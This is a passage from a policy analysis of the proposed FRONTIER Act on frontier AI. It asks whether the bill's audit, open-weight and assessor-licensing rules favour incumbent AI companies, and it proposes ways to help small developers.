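Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. It is natural to suspect capture here because some of the largest AI companies are asking for regulation. According to the newsletter amuse on X, Vice President JD Vance said in September that he wanted to "regulate smartly" but was uneasy about these companies' requests. The newsletter also cites a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which Joshua Levine treats auditing procedures as a natural place for capture to occur.

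There is some evidence that AI companies have influenced regulation. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, says that OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and that a federal law modelled on them would therefore face less resistance from industry. King traces the idea of licensed private assessors to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

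Supporters reply that small companies are exempt. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, says a federal framework should target only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and should reduce the concentration of power. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and an original cosponsor of the bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies.

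Exempting small companies is a good answer to the complaint about fees. It is a weaker answer to the complaints about scarce auditors and influence over the standard, because both problems can hurt a company long before it is large enough to need an audit. The exemption also does not help a well-funded newcomer such as Marlow, the kind of company most likely to overtake the incumbents.

However, the wording of the FRONTIER Act does not fit the simplest version of the capture charge. Incumbents who wanted to slow Marlow down would want the law to cover it, but the bill, which OpenAI partly supports, exempts Marlow from audits. Anthropic's proposal would cover Marlow, but for an obvious safety reason, since Marlow's model is as good at hacking as Harrier. The same clause can protect the public and burden a rival, so guessing at a company's motives won't show whether the clause is good.

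Capture can also make rules too weak. If companies helped write a law so that they could comply without changing much, it would do little to deter new competitors or protect the public. The FRONTIER Act has no clear penalty for inadequate safeguards, which looks more like this kind of capture than a barrier to competition. But industry influence doesn't always remove a law's demanding parts. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiating the Illinois law, and it still requires yearly audits.

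### Open-weight models

Small companies can build products on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Rules that discouraged developers from releasing these models could therefore strengthen the incumbents considerably.

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models, but its financial tests favour developers that give their models away, because such developers may earn too little revenue to count as large. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

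Downstream companies may have the opposite problem. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends $50,000 adapting it for dentists. The Act counts the original training along with later changes, so the start-up might become a frontier developer itself. It would then have to publish risk reports and report incidents within 72 hours. The start-up could argue that it never "trained" the original model, but a six-person company shouldn't have to hire a lawyer to find out whether it is covered. Congress could count only each company's own computing, unless its changes made the model substantially more dangerous.

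The standard for passing could also exclude some open-weight models. Calder can vet its customers and monitor what they do, but neither safeguard works once people run a model on their own computers. An assessor therefore has to judge an open-weight model as if every removable filter were absent. Many would still pass because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but some that could have passed as paid services would fail, which would benefit the incumbents.

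That may be justified for the most dangerous models, but the regulator should compare each release with what is already available. If criminals can download five models that write the same attack code, blocking a sixth does little except hurt its developer. The Act makes this comparison difficult. Its exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so the five existing models would not count. Without this wording, one reckless release could lower the standard for every later one. An assessor could address both concerns by measuring how much a new model adds to existing dangers, and treating any model that makes attacks easier, cheaper or more reliable as a new risk.

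### Helping small developers

The FRONTIER Act's tiers already spare most small companies, though the rules for entering each tier need revising. A newcomer could have a year, instead of 90 days, to arrange its first audit if it had a quick government test in the meantime. Penalties could also depend on a company's size. The maximum of $1 million a day applies equally to a tiny laboratory and to Calder, whereas Anthropic proposes penalties that scale with a developer's worldwide revenue.

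Public money would help small developers and make auditors more independent. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common industry fund. Suppose four incumbents each spend $12 billion a year, a newcomer spends $2 billion, and each developer's audit costs $10 million. A levy of 0.1% of spending would raise the $50 million needed for all five audits. Each incumbent would pay $12 million and the newcomer $2 million, instead of $10 million each.

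The government could also do more of the testing itself. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to King, who thinks Congress should still invest heavily in it. That would be ten times what Congress allowed the agency in 2024. Small developers exempt from audits could get a voluntary one through CAISI at a low price, which would help them win customers who want proof of safety.

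Deadlines matter more to a company without an existing product, so a rule against unexplained extensions would help newcomers most. amuse on X proposes that assessors also publish their waiting times and give written reasons when they fail a developer. Congress could then see whether newcomers were waiting longer than incumbents, and Marlow could use the reasons to fix the problem or challenge the decision.

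More licensed assessors would shorten the queue, but easier licensing could also let in bad ones, and a developer might pick the least demanding. The newsletter calls for regular tests of assessors' performance to guard against this. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment would also stop Calder from reserving the best assessor years in advance. A licence could require each assessor to keep one place in six for a company it has not assessed before.

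It would also help if developers could reuse their evidence when they change assessors. If Marlow's first assessor goes out of business, the second could accept the existing 3,000 test runs after repeating a sample of them, which would be much cheaper than starting again. The second assessor should still form its own judgement, because otherwise a developer could carry a lenient verdict from one assessor to the next.

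Large companies' influence over the standard is the hardest advantage to remove. The Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules and accept comments from anyone, but a company with 40 policy staff can comment on every paragraph, while a start-up may not notice the deadline. The regulator could pay independent researchers and small developers to take part, publish its meetings with companies, and explain which requests it accepted. It should also write the rules in terms of results wherever it can. A limit of one unauthorised attack in 100,000 sessions would give Marlow a fair chance to prove that its unfamiliar design works, whereas a rule requiring a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would force it to build something more like Harrier.
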